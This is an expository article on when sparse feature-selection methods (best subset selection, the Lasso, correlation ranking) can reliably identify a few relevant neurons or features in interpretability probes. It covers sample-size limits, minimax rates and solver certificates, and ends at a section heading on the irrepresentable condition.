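# Statistical guarantees for selecting a few features in interpretability probes and attributions

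## What is being selected, and what would a guarantee promise?

Pythia-6.9B, a language model from the research group EleutherAI, has 32 layers. The feed-forward part of each layer (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) contains 16,384 neurons, each of which produces one number for every piece of text the model reads. Suppose a researcher reports that 8 of the neurons in one layer signal French text. Interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, produces many claims that a few candidates out of thousands account for the thing of interest. There are about 1.3 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 8 neurons out of 16,384, so the claim that these 8 are the right ones is a strong one. Sparse estimation is the branch of statistics that deals with such choices, and its theorems give the conditions under which a selection can be trusted.

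The example is invented but close to real work. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched the Pythia models for small sets of neurons that predict the language of a passage. It used 28,084 passages of European Parliament proceedings in nine languages and averaged each neuron's output over each passage.

An activation is the number that a unit inside a network produces on a given input. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a labelled property, such as "this text is French", from activations. An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input, or one part of the network, contributed to the model's output. One way to get these scores is to repeatedly hide random parts of the input and regress the output on which parts were hidden.

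Neurons are not always the natural units to list, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated properties. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys one explanation, superposition, which is the hypothesis that networks represent more properties than they have dimensions. The paper writes an activation vector as a weighted sum of directions, h = Wf, where each column of W is the direction for one property, such as "is written in French", and the matching entry of f is the strength of that property in the input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns such directions from unlabelled activations and rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. The learned directions form a dictionary, and each is called a dictionary feature. A "candidate feature" is any variable that the selection may choose, whether a neuron,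 a dictionary feature or a part of the input.

### One equation, three problems

All of these selections can use the same equation. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over $\ell_q$-balls*, write it as

$$Y = X\beta^* + w.$$

Y is a list of n observed values. X is the design matrix, with one row per observation and one column for each of the d candidate features. The vector β\* holds the unknown true coefficients, and w is noise, assumed to be Gaussian with variance σ². The support is the set of features with nonzero true coefficients, and s is its size. "Sparse" means that s is much smaller than d.

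In the French-neuron example, a row is a passage, a column is a neuron and Y is the language label. A yes-or-no label does not strictly fit an equation with Gaussian noise. In probing papers, the probe is usually a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of the label as a weighted sum of the columns, but the question of which columns to use is the same. The equation covers three problems, which differ in the source of X.

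| Problem | Y | A row of X | A column of X | Who or what fixes X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labels of the texts | One text or token | One neuron's or dictionary feature's activations | The network: X holds observed activations |
| Mask attribution | The model's outputs | One random mask | One part of the input, hidden or shown | The experimenter: X holds random masks |
| Dictionary decomposition | One activation vector | One coordinate of that vector | One dictionary direction | The training run: X holds the learned directions |

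Guarantees depend on X, and researchers can choose X directly only in mask attribution. When they train a probe, they choose the texts, but the network's weights determine which neurons fire together on them. In dictionary decomposition, the rows of X are the coordinates of one vector, so n is the width of the layer and collecting more data cannot increase it. For example, a vector from the residual stream of Pythia-6.9B, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to, has 4,096 coordinates.

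### Fitting with few coefficients

Write ‖β‖₀ for the number of non-zero entries of β. The most literal way to look for k features is the l0-constrained problem, which statisticians call best subset selection:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \|Y-X\beta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\beta\|_0 \le k.$$

It asks for the k columns that fit Y best in squared error. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) notes that the problem is nonconvex and NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly. The l0-penalised version replaces the limit with a charge of λ₀ per feature, as in *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks* (2025):

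$$\min_{\beta}\ \|Y-X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda_0\|\beta\|_0.$$

The two versions are closely related. A penalised solution with k non-zero coefficients is also a best fit among all vectors with at most k, since any better fit among them would have had a lower penalised total. But there may be some numbers of features that no penalty selects. Suppose the squared error is 10 with no neurons, 9 with the best single neuron and 2 with the best pair. The single neuron has a lower penalised total than no neurons only if λ₀ is below 1, and a lower total than the pair only if λ₀ is above 7, so no penalty selects exactly one neuron.

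The Lasso charges for the sum of absolute coefficients, ‖β‖₁, instead of their number:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|Y-X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_1.$$

This l1 penalty makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is global and ordinary solvers can find it. *Robust subset selection* (2020) describes the Lasso as a convex relaxation of best subsets and notes that k, unlike λ, sets the number of features directly.

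The penalties also have different effects on the coefficients that remain nonzero. For example, suppose the columns of X are perpendicular and have length one, and ordinary least squares gives coefficients of 3, 1.2 and 0.4. With λ₀ = 1, the l0 penalty leaves every coefficient whose square exceeds 1 unchanged and sets the rest to zero, which gives 3, 1.2 and 0. With λ = 1, the Lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by 1, stopping at zero, which gives the same support but coefficients of 2, 0.2 and 0.

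### Prediction, coefficients and support

A fit can therefore be good in one sense and bad in another. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish three losses. Prediction loss is the average squared difference between the fitted and true values of Xβ. Coefficient loss is the distance between the estimate and β\*. Model selection loss is zero if the estimate has exactly the true support and one otherwise. A method that brings this loss to zero achieves support recovery.

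Suppose two neurons, A and B, are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.99. The true coefficients are (1, 0), so only A belongs to the support. A fitting method might return any of the answers below. The prediction errors are averages over new inputs, in units where the signal has variance 1.

| Fitted coefficients (A, B) | Prediction error | Squared coefficient error | Support |
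|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.02 | 2 | Wrong neuron |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.005 | 0.5 | One neuron too many |
| (0.97, 0.02) | 0.0001 | 0.0013 | One neuron too many |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | Correct |

The fit (0, 1) selects the wrong neuron, yet its prediction error is only 2% of the signal's variance. Its coefficients are less accurate than setting both to zero, which would give a squared error of 1. The fit (0.97, 0.02) is nearly perfect on both numerical measures but includes a neuron that is not in the true model. The fit (0.5, 0), the kind that heavy l1 shrinkage produces, predicts worst of the three but has exactly the right support. The wrong neuron can predict well because it is correlated with the right one. If the correlation were zero, prediction error would equal squared coefficient error for every fit, and (0, 1) would have a prediction error of 2.

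Most interpretability claims need the correct support. A researcher who names 8 French neurons usually wants to use the list, either to delete those neurons and see what changes or to explain how the layer works. A near-duplicate that rises and falls with the right neuron on the test texts may be useless for either purpose. A monitor that only has to flag French text, however, doesn't need the true support as long as its predictions stay accurate. Even the true support is not enough for a causal claim. Support recovery concerns which columns belong in a statistical model of Y, and finding out whether the network uses them takes an intervention. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, and they rank reading a property off the activations well below showing that intervening on it changes the network's behaviour.

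However, researchers mostly report predictive performance. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) follows a common procedure over 113 classification tasks. It ranks neurons or dictionary features by the difference between their average activations on positive and negative examples, keeps the top k (from 1 to 32) and fits an l1-penalised logistic regression. It then reports the test AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The (0, 1) fit would do very well on such a test. Relatedly, Gurnee and colleagues warn that a search for the sparsest classifier may pass over important neurons because they are redundant within the dataset.

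There is direct evidence that a model can predict well without selecting meaningful features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a sentiment probe that reached nontrivial cross-validated accuracy on 300 film-review sentences, even though it was run on a BERT language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a method for detecting factual errors from feed-forward neurons, found that random sets of neurons performed competitively with the selected set. Selection did help on the question set TriviaQA, where the chosen neurons beat the average random draw from the same layers for every model and budget. The paper interprets the selected neurons as efficient coordinates for a compact predictor, not the only neurons with the information, which seems right. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) similarly found that stable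 predictions on ordinary regression data did not imply stable rankings of feature importance.

Tuning a method for prediction can make its feature selection less accurate. In the simulations of *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017), the regularised subset methods that predicted well kept more features than the true support contained, and the best l1 models kept even more.

Simulations make such comparisons possible because whoever writes the simulation knows β\*. This let *Fast Best Subset Selection* (Hazimeh and Mazumder, 2018) compare methods on prediction, estimation and variable selection. Nobody knows β\* for a layer of Pythia-6.9B, so nobody can compute the selection loss of a list of French neurons. A theorem can substitute for that measurement if its assumptions hold. Stronger claims need more assumptions. For the Lasso, *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) derives a modest bound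 on prediction error without any condition on the design matrix, but its result for variable selection needs one condition on how the columns relate to each other and another on the size of the true coefficients.

### The best that any method could do

A failure of the Lasso might be the Lasso's fault, or it might reflect a limit that no method can escape. Minimax risk separates the two cases. Choose a loss L and a class of possible truths, here all coefficient vectors with at most s non-zero entries. The risk of an estimator is its expected loss, and the minimax risk is the smallest worst-case risk that any estimator can achieve over the class:

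$$\min_{\hat\beta}\ \max_{\|\beta^*\|_0\le s}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L(\hat\beta,\beta^*)\right].$$

The minimum is taken over every possible procedure, including ones too slow to run in practice. A lower bound on this minimum therefore applies to every method. Finding one method that achieves an upper bound is enough to prove it.

The answer depends heavily on the loss. Let neurons A and B now be exact copies of each other, and let the truth be either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Both truths generate the same data, so an estimator behaves the same way under either. The best worst-case estimate is (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared coefficient error of 0.5 under both truths, however many examples there are. Any rule for picking the support is wrong at least half the time under one of the two truths. Prediction error is unaffected, since the two truths make identical predictions. More generally, Raskutti and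 colleagues point out that if a nonzero sparse vector Δ satisfies XΔ = 0, no method can distinguish β\* = 0 from β\* = Δ.

The same difficulty arises for explanations of networks more broadly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, a statistical term meaning that the parameters inferred from data under given assumptions are unique. A worst case is a pessimistic standard, and a particular network may pose less difficulty than the worst member of the class.

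### What the standard assumptions say

Many of the cleanest theorems assume that the entries of X are independent Gaussian draws. This assumption combines separate assumptions about columns, rows and tails.

Independent columns mean that the activation of one neuron carries no information about the activation of any other, which rules out the near-duplicates A and B. Independent rows mean that one observation carries no information about another, which is fairly plausible when every row comes from a different document, as in the parliamentary data, but much less so when a probe uses many tokens from one text. Gaussian tails mean that each column follows a bell curve, where a value more than five standard deviations from the mean turns up about once in 1.7 million draws. A bell curve would poorly describe a neuron that responded only to French, because its activation would be near zero on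 eight passages in nine and high on the ninth.

Even if X were perfect, the equation itself would be open to doubt. The theorems assume that a sparse β\* exists and that Xβ\* plus noise produced Y. In a probe this assumption is false, though often useful, because the neurons respond to the French text rather than making it French. The true coefficients are then just those of the best linear prediction over the whole population of texts, and there is no guarantee that most of them are zero. If 3,000 neurons each carry a little information about whether a text is French, the true support has 3,000 members, and a list of 8 is a good summary of that larger set. With masks, the noise term must include every interaction between parts of the input, such as two words that matter only together. In dictionary decomposition, it must include any part of the activation that the dictionary has no direction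 for.

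## How many examples does choosing k features need, and can the best k be found?

Suppose the convenient assumptions hold, so that the columns of X are independent Gaussian draws with variance 1, exactly 8 of the 16,384 neurons have nonzero coefficients, and the researcher knows this number. The selection can still go wrong because the texts may contain too little information to identify the 8 neurons, or because the computer may fail to find the set that fits the texts best even when they contain enough.

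### Counting bits

Naming one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, so naming one of the 1.3 × 10²⁹ possible sets of 8 neurons takes about 97 bits. The approximation k log(d/k), used throughout this literature, gives 8 × log₂ 2,048 = 88 bits.

Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran (2008), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery*, treat support recovery as a communication problem. The support is the message, X is the codebook that turns the message into a signal Xβ\*, and w is the noise on the line. Information theory limits how much a noisy value can carry. With Gaussian noise, each example carries at most

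$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR})\ \text{bits},$$

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of Xβ\* divided by σ². If signal and noise have equal variance, that is half a bit per example, so finding the 8 neurons takes at least 97/0.5, or about 194 examples. A yes-or-no label has its own limit, even without noise. If one passage in nine is French, each label carries at most 0.50 bits, which leads to almost the same minimum.

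Fano's inequality turns this limit on information into a limit on accuracy. Suppose a method names the wrong set with probability p. A colleague who knows the true set could correct its answer with a short message. One bit is enough to indicate whether the answer is right, and when it is wrong, at most log₂ N more bits name the right set. On average, then, the uncertainty that remains after seeing the method's answer is at most 1 + p log₂ N bits. But if the examples carry only I bits about the support, at least log₂ N − I bits of uncertainty must remain. Combining the two gives

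$$p \ \ge\ 1-\frac{I+1}{\log_2 N}.$$

With 100 examples at half a bit each, I is at most 50 bits, so every method selects the wrong set at least 47% of the time. With 50 examples, that minimum rises to 73%.

The minimum number of examples depends far more on noise than on the number of candidates. Doubling the list to 32,768 neurons adds 8 bits, or 16 examples at half a bit each. But if the 8 neurons together explain 20% of the variance of Y instead of 50%, the minimum rises from 194 examples to about 600, and if they explain 2%, it rises to about 6,600.

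### The smallest possible coefficient error

An estimate that misses a tiny coefficient fails exact support recovery but can still have a small squared coefficient error, because it is close to β\*. To adapt the Fano argument to squared error, Raskutti and colleagues construct a large collection of k-sparse vectors, each at least δ away from every other. For k = 8 and d = 16,384, the collection has at least 2.8 × 10¹⁴ vectors, so it takes 48 bits to identify one. If an estimator's error were always below δ/2, its estimate would identify the vector that generated the data.

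If δ is small, though, all these vectors produce nearly the same Y. The n examples then carry an amount of information of order nδ²/σ² about which vector is the true one. Identification fails when this amount is well below the logarithm of the number of vectors, which is of order k log(d/k). Setting the two equal and solving for δ² gives the minimax rate:

$$\min_{\hat\beta}\max_{\|\beta^*\|_0\le k}\mathbb{E}\|\hat\beta-\beta^*\|_2^2\ \asymp\ \frac{\sigma^2\,k\log(d/k)}{n}.$$

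The symbol ≍ means "equal up to constant factors", and the logarithm is now natural. For the French neurons, the right-hand side is 61σ²/n. If a researcher knew in advance which 8 neurons mattered, ordinary regression on them would have an error of about 8σ²/n. Not knowing which neurons matter therefore multiplies the error by roughly 7.6, ignoring constant factors. Regression on all 16,384 neurons would have an error of at least 16,384σ²/n, and with fewer than 16,384 examples it would have no unique solution.

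The two halves of this result need different conditions on X. The lower bound requires that no combination of up to 2k columns be too large: ‖Xθ‖₂/√n must be at most κᵤ‖θ‖₂ for every θ with at most 2k nonzero entries. Without such a cap, the signal could be so strong that each example carried much more information. The matching upper bound also requires that no such combination be too small:

$$\frac{\|X\theta\|_2}{\sqrt n}\ \ge\ \kappa_\ell\|\theta\|_2\quad\text{with }\kappa_\ell>0,\ \text{for every }\theta\text{ with }\|\theta\|_0\le 2k.$$

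2k appears because the difference between two k-sparse vectors can have up to 2k nonzero entries. The condition therefore rules out the indistinguishable vectors described earlier, whose difference Δ satisfies XΔ = 0. Under both conditions, least squares over all k-subsets attains the rate, but the bound is proportional to 1/κ_ℓ⁴, so halving κ_ℓ makes it 16 times larger.

Sparsity stops helping when k log(d/k) is large compared with n. Verzelen (2010), in *Minimax risks for sparse regressions*, found that the minimax risks then become very large, and that reducing the dimension first does not prevent this. For 8 neurons, k log(d/k) is 61, and any serious probing dataset has more examples than that. For the earlier case of 3,000 weakly informative neurons, it is about 5,100, so a few thousand passages would be too few for any method to estimate all the coefficients well.

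### Prediction error for any design matrix

Prediction is easier to guarantee. Theorem 4(b) of Raskutti and colleagues covers best subset selection, or l0 search. For any X whatsoever, with probability greater than 1 − exp(−10k log(d/k)), the minimax prediction error satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\|X(\hat\beta-\beta^*)\|_2^2\ \le\ 81\,\frac{\sigma^2\,k\log(d/k)}{n}.$$

There is no condition on how strongly the columns correlate. The proof shows why none is necessary. Let Δ = β̂ − β\*. Since β\* is one of the vectors in the search, the winner β̂ must fit Y at least as well. Substituting Y = Xβ\* + w into that comparison and expanding gives

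$$\|X\Delta\|_2^2\ \le\ 2\,w^{\top}X\Delta.$$

So the prediction error XΔ can be large only if it lines up with the noise. Δ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so XΔ lies in the space spanned by some set of 2k columns. The part of the noise in any one such space has expected squared length at most 2kσ². The search may choose a space that contains more of the noise than this, but even the largest noise component over all such spaces has squared length of order σ²k log(d/k). Dividing by n gives the rate.

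The argument depends on the number of spaces and their dimension, not on the angles between columns. If anything, correlation helps, because correlated columns span similar spaces and so give fewer separate chances to fit noise. If all columns are identical, like the exact copies of A and B earlier, the prediction error is of order 1/n, much smaller than the upper bound, while the worst-case coefficient error is infinite. A lower bound on prediction error therefore needs a condition such as κ_ℓ > 0, although the upper bound does not.

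The theorem assumes Gaussian noise and a truth with at most k nonzero coefficients, and it measures error only on the n texts used in the search. Raskutti and colleagues show that, for Gaussian rows, the average squared size of a sparse vector's predictions on the sample matches its population value up to constant factors. This result requires that n exceed a multiple of k log(d/k) and that no sparse combination of features have zero variance. The guarantee then extends to new texts. The theorem's constant is also large. For the 28,084 parliamentary passages, the rate is 0.2% of σ², but the bound with its constant included is 18% of σ², so the theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales than for predicting its value.

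Few real problems have coefficients that are exactly zero, so Raskutti and colleagues also treat soft sparsity, in which the coefficients may all be nonzero but most must be small. For some q between 0 and 1, the sum of |βⱼ|^q must be at most a radius R. The squared coefficient error and the prediction error then both scale as

$$R\left(\frac{\sigma^2\log d}{n}\right)^{1-q/2}.$$

Apart from the noise level, this is the error from estimating the largest R(log d/n)^(−q/2) coefficients and ignoring the rest. As n grows, more coefficients become worth estimating. At q = 1, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

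For this softer problem, least squares over the allowed vectors may have a prediction risk far above the minimum when the columns are strongly correlated, as Zhang (2013) points out in *Nearly optimal minimax estimator for high-dimensional sparse linear regression*. His estimator leaves the observed values unchanged in a few dominant directions and applies least squares to the rest. It comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimax prediction risk for any design matrix, and a version of it runs in polynomial time for q = 1.

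### Weak but real features

Suppose seven of the true coefficients equal 1, the eighth equals 0.1, and σ = 1. Leaving out the eighth neuron makes the support wrong but adds only 0.01 to the squared coefficient error.

Finding the last neuron takes far more than the roughly 64 examples given by the counting argument above, even though the total signal is strong, with an SNR of about 7. If the researcher already knew the seven strong neurons, they would still have to pick the last one from 16,377 candidates, which takes 14 bits. That neuron has an SNR of 0.01 on its own, so each example carries only 0.007 bits about which neuron it is. Wang and colleagues derive a bound of this form, which gives a minimum of about 1,800 examples. If the last neuron's coefficient were 0.01, the minimum would be about 180,000. The strength of the other seven doesn't affect these minimums, so support recovery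 can be arbitrarily hard even when the total signal is arbitrarily strong.

The same thing appears in the fitted coefficients. With 1,000 examples, the weak neuron's estimate averages 0.1 and each irrelevant neuron's averages 0, both with a standard deviation of about 0.03. But among the 16,376 irrelevant neurons, the estimate farthest from zero is typically about 4.1 standard deviations away, or 0.13. So an irrelevant neuron usually looks more important than the weak one. It takes around 1,700 examples for the weak neuron's estimate to be larger in magnitude than every irrelevant neuron's half the time.

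For this reason, theorems about support recovery assume a minimum-signal condition: every true coefficient must be at least some β_min in absolute value. Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, worked out how n depends on it for independent Gaussian columns. If (n − k)β²_min grows without limit, best subset selection recovers the support with probability approaching one when

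$$n\ >\ C\max\left\{k\log\frac{d}{k},\ \frac{\sigma^2\log(d-k)}{\beta_{\min}^2}\right\}$$

for some constant C. No method can do so reliably when n is below a smaller constant times σ² log(d/k)/β²_min.

Wainwright's proof of the first result groups the wrong sets by how many true neurons they miss. It bounds the chance that any set in each group fits better than the true set, then adds up these bounds. There are 131,008 sets that miss exactly one of the 8 true neurons, and about 1.3 × 10²⁹ that miss all of them. A set that misses all 8 rarely fits better than the true set because it leaves a lot of signal unexplained, but the huge number of such distant sets produces the k log(d/k) term. The β_min term comes from the near misses, since a set that misses only one weak neuron leaves very little signal unexplained.

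Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, give a sharper constant. In the notation used here, even exhaustive search fails, with probability approaching one as k and d grow, if n is below roughly

$$\frac{2\sigma^2\log(d-k)}{\beta_{\min}^2}+k-1.$$

For a coefficient of 0.1σ, the formula gives about 1,950 examples. With 28,084 independent passages, the same formula implies that coefficients below about 0.026σ are too small to detect, when each neuron is scaled to have variance 1. A published list of 8 neurons can therefore be at most a list of those above the detection limit, and is not evidence that there are no others.

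Fletcher and colleagues also analyse a very simple method, which computes each column's correlation with Y and keeps the k largest. For independent columns and a fixed SNR, it needs only a constant factor more examples than exhaustive search. With 8 equal coefficients and a total SNR of 1, exhaustive search fails below 162 examples according to the formula above (the bit count gives a slightly higher minimum), while the guarantee for correlation ranking starts at about 1,240. The gap widens with less noise because the ranking scores one neuron at a time, so the other seven act as extra noise.

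Probing papers often rank neurons by mean difference, which gives the same ranking as correlation when the neurons have equal variance. This ranking works reasonably well when neurons are independent. Gao and Aragam (2025) note in *Optimality and computational barriers in variable selection under dependence* that methods that score variables one at a time typically fail when the variables are dependent.

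Gao and Aragam extend the sample-size result to correlated Gaussian features. Up to constants and a factor of log k, the optimal number of examples is

$$\max\left\{\frac{\sigma^2\log d}{\omega\,\beta_{\min}^2},\ \log\binom{d-k}{k}\right\}.$$

The new quantity ω measures how much one set of k features varies once another set of k is known. More exactly, it is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the conditional covariance of the features that the sets do not share. It equals 1 for independent features with variance 1. For neurons A and B, whose correlation is 0.99, it is at most 0.02, so the first term is at least 50 times larger than for independent features. Best subset selection attains the optimum. If the researcher knows only an upper limit on k, a version that penalizes the number of features also attains it, with the limit in place of k. Gao and Aragam also prove, under standard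 complexity assumptions, that no polynomial-time method can attain the optimum in general.

Features that are usually zero can also increase the number of examples needed. Wang and colleagues studied matrices in which each entry is nonzero with probability γ, with the nonzero entries scaled up to keep the variance at 1. The zeros can have no effect, a small effect or a dramatic effect on the number of examples needed, depending on γ and the other parameters. For instance, if a single true feature with SNR 1 is active on 1% of texts, each example provides at most 0.11 bits of information instead of 0.5, because it can reveal little more than whether the feature was active and, if so, how strongly. The minimum number of examples for finding that feature among 16,384 candidates rises from about 26 to 114, even though the average signal strength is the same.

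### Finding the best-fitting subset

All of these guarantees for best subset selection assume that the best subset can be found. A computer checking a billion sets per second would need about 4 trillion years to check every set of 8 neurons. Fletcher and colleagues ran their exhaustive-search simulations with only 20 or 40 candidates.

Although best subset selection is NP-hard, particular instances can still be solved. In *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015) rewrote the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and gave it to a general-purpose solver. They estimated that better algorithms and hardware had together made such solvers 200 billion times faster between 1990 and 2014. According to *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and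 the Lasso*, this approach can handle hundreds or even thousands of candidates, whereas statisticians had long thought the problem out of reach beyond 30 or 40.

A common formulation gives each neuron j a switch zⱼ that is 0 or 1, requires βⱼ = 0 when the switch is off, and allows at most k switches to be on. The solver then uses branch-and-bound:

1. It finds some good set of k neurons, whose squared error is an upper bound on the best possible error. Suppose this is 100.
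2. It lets the switches take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxed problem is convex and easy, and its minimum is a lower bound on the error of every real subset.
3. It splits the problem in two, with neuron 17 on in one branch and off in the other, and computes a lower bound for each.
4. If the branch without neuron 17 has a lower bound of 104, no set in that branch can beat 100, and the solver discards all of them without looking at any.
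5. It continues splitting and discarding until the upper and lower bounds meet.

Solvers speed this up by adding cutting planes, which are linear constraints that every whole-number solution satisfies but some fractional solutions violate. These constraints raise the lower bounds, so the solver can discard branches sooner. *Robust subset selection* notes that commercial solvers combine both techniques with elaborate heuristics and declare a solution optimal once the bounds converge.

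A user can also stop early. If the best set so far has an error of 100 and the overall lower bound is 95, its error is at most 5.3% above the minimum. Bertsimas and colleagues emphasise this guarantee. They also start the solver from a good set found with a discrete version of gradient descent.

Faster methods don't prove that the set they choose is the best one. Forward stepwise selection starts with no neurons and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit. Choosing 8 takes about 131,000 small regressions, but the method never removes a neuron, so it can't undo an early mistake. Suppose the label equals the difference between two neurons whose correlation is 0.9, and a third neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with the label. Each of the first two has a correlation of only 0.22 with the label, so forward stepwise selection picks the third neuron first. The best pair that includes the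 third neuron explains 28% of the label's variance, while the first two together explain all of it.

Iterative hard thresholding revises all the coefficients at once. It takes a gradient step to reduce the squared error, sets all but the k largest coefficients to zero, and repeats:

$$\beta\ \leftarrow\ H_k\!\left(\beta+\eta X^{\top}(Y-X\beta)\right),$$

where H_k keeps the k largest entries and η is the step size. Starting from zero, the first step keeps the k columns with the largest inner products with Y, which is correlation ranking when the columns are standardised. Later steps can replace a neuron that entered early. With a small enough step size, the squared error never increases, but the method may settle on a set that is not the best one.

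| Method | Work for 8 of 16,384 neurons | Guarantee about the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 1.3 × 10²⁹ regressions | Best subset |
| Branch-and-bound | Unpredictable; exponential at worst | Best subset, or a bound on the gap |
| Forward stepwise | About 131,000 regressions | None for any design matrix |
| Iterative hard thresholding | Two passes through X per step | None for any design matrix |
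| Correlation ranking | One pass through X | None for any design matrix |

Some fast methods have guarantees if X meets certain conditions. Gao and Aragam cite a splicing algorithm that swaps groups of variables in and out. It solves the problem in polynomial time if X satisfies a restriction on how small sets of its columns relate.

### A certificate is not a guarantee about the truth

When the bounds meet, the solver has proved that no other set of 8 neurons fits these n examples better. The proof applies only to this sample, so the 8 neurons may not be the true support.

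If the labels are shuffled at random, no neuron has anything to do with them, but the solver still returns a set of 8 neurons with a valid proof that it fits best. With 1,000 examples and independent Gaussian activations, the 8 neurons most correlated with the shuffled labels explain about 11% of the labels' variance by chance, and the best subset explains at least as much. In the less artificial case of the weak neuron from earlier, the best-fitting set for 1,000 examples usually contains an irrelevant neuron in its place. A longer search cannot fix that, because the wrong set does fit those examples better.

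A certificate is evidence about the true set only when combined with a theorem such as Wainwright's. If the true model is sparse and linear, its coefficients are large enough and n is large enough, then the best-fitting set is the true one with high probability, and the certificate shows that the solver found it. The solver does not check any of these conditions. A small optimality gap also doesn't mean that the list is nearly right, because two sets can have almost the same squared error and no neurons in common.

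An uncertified list can also be correct. If there are many examples and the neurons are nearly independent, correlation ranking finds the true support, although it doesn't prove anything about the fit. An exact solver is therefore most useful for interpretability when the data are sufficient to identify the support but the neurons are too correlated for simple methods to find it.

### Best subset and the Lasso at high and low noise

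Even with unlimited computation, the Lasso would sometimes be a better choice than best subset selection. In simulations by Bertsimas and colleagues, best subset selection gave sparser models and better predictions than the Lasso. *Extended Comparisons* repeated and extended these simulations, and found that best subset selection generally predicted better at high signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), and the Lasso at low SNR. Forward stepwise selection, which is greedy, performed about as well as best subset selection throughout, so exact search gained little in those experiments.

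Two of its examples show the reversal. With 70 examples, 30 candidates, 5 true features, an SNR of 0.7 and moderate correlation between neighbouring features, the Lasso was more accurate than either subset method. Both subset methods were more accurate than the Lasso with an SNR of 2 and no correlation. Each comparison averaged 20 repetitions. The two settings differ in correlation as well as noise, so they don't isolate the effect of noise.

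This happens because searching for the best features causes overfitting. A regression on 8 neurons chosen in advance fits only 8 parameters to the data, while a regression on the best 8 of 16,384 also fits the choice of neurons. The results with shuffled labels show how much noise that choice can fit. Statisticians measure how closely the fitted values follow the noise in Y with effective degrees of freedom. For best subset selection, these can be far greater than k. For the Lasso, they equal the expected number of selected features, because shrinking the coefficients offsets the extra overfitting from the search. Shrinkage also makes the Lasso's fitted values change smoothly with the data, while those of best subset selection jump whenever a different set of features becomes the best. When the signal is strong, the search makes few mistakes, so shrinkage only adds bias.

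The range of noise levels in a simulation largely determines which method looks better. Bertsimas and colleagues used SNRs of roughly 2 to 10. At an SNR of 6, a perfect model explains 86% of the variance, which *Extended Comparisons* calls "unheard of" for noisy observational data. It suggests that 20% is more typical, which is an SNR of 0.25. Neural probes don't all have SNRs that low. The language of a passage is an unusually clear label, and a few neurons may predict it almost perfectly. Whether a statement is true is probably a noisier label. The noise also includes whatever k neurons cannot capture, so the same label can have a high SNR in one layer and a low one in another.

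The overall winner in *Extended Comparisons* was neither method but a compromise, the relaxed Lasso. It uses the Lasso to choose the features, then averages the Lasso's coefficients with those from an ordinary regression on the same features:

$$\hat\beta^{\text{relax}}=\gamma\,\hat\beta^{\text{lasso}}+(1-\gamma)\,\hat\beta^{\text{LS}},\qquad 0\le\gamma\le1.$$

In the earlier example with perpendicular columns, the Lasso gave coefficients of 2, 0.2 and 0, and least squares on the two selected columns gives 3, 1.2 and 0. With γ = 0.5, the relaxed Lasso gives 2.5, 0.7 and 0. Tuning γ lets the data determine how much shrinkage to keep. The relaxed Lasso predicted about as well as the Lasso at low SNR and about as well as best subset selection at high SNR. With 500 examples and 100 candidates, fitting 100 values of λ and 10 of γ took less than a hundredth of a second. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage*,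 from the same year, instead keeps the limit on the number of features and adds shrinkage to the coefficients.

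## When does an l1 penalty find the right features?

The Lasso replaces a search over 1.3 × 10²⁹ sets of neurons with one convex problem. Whether it selects the right neurons depends largely on how closely the activations of irrelevant neurons can match those of relevant ones. This follows from the conditions that every Lasso solution satisfies.

### The optimality conditions

Scale every neuron to mean 0 and variance 1 over the texts, and divide the squared error by n so that λ doesn't have to grow with the dataset:

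$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{2n}\|Y-X\beta\|_2^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_1.$$

Let c_j be the covariance between neuron j and the residual Y − Xβ̂, the part of Y that the fit leaves unexplained. Changing neuron j's coefficient by a small amount t lowers the first term by about c_j t. If the coefficient is currently zero, the change also adds λ|t| to the penalty, so it is worth making only if |c_j| exceeds λ. If the coefficient is already positive, it can move either way, and at the minimum the gain and the cost must balance exactly. This gives

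$$c_j=\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat\beta_j)\ \text{ if }\hat\beta_j\neq 0,\qquad |c_j|\le\lambda\ \text{ if }\hat\beta_j=0.$$

Because the problem is convex, any β̂ that meets these conditions is a solution. The Lasso shrinks the coefficients of the neurons it selects, so each of them keeps a covariance of magnitude exactly λ with the residual, whereas ordinary least squares would leave none. The residual therefore contains some of the true neurons' signal, and the Lasso can select an irrelevant neuron that correlates with it.

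### The irrepresentable condition

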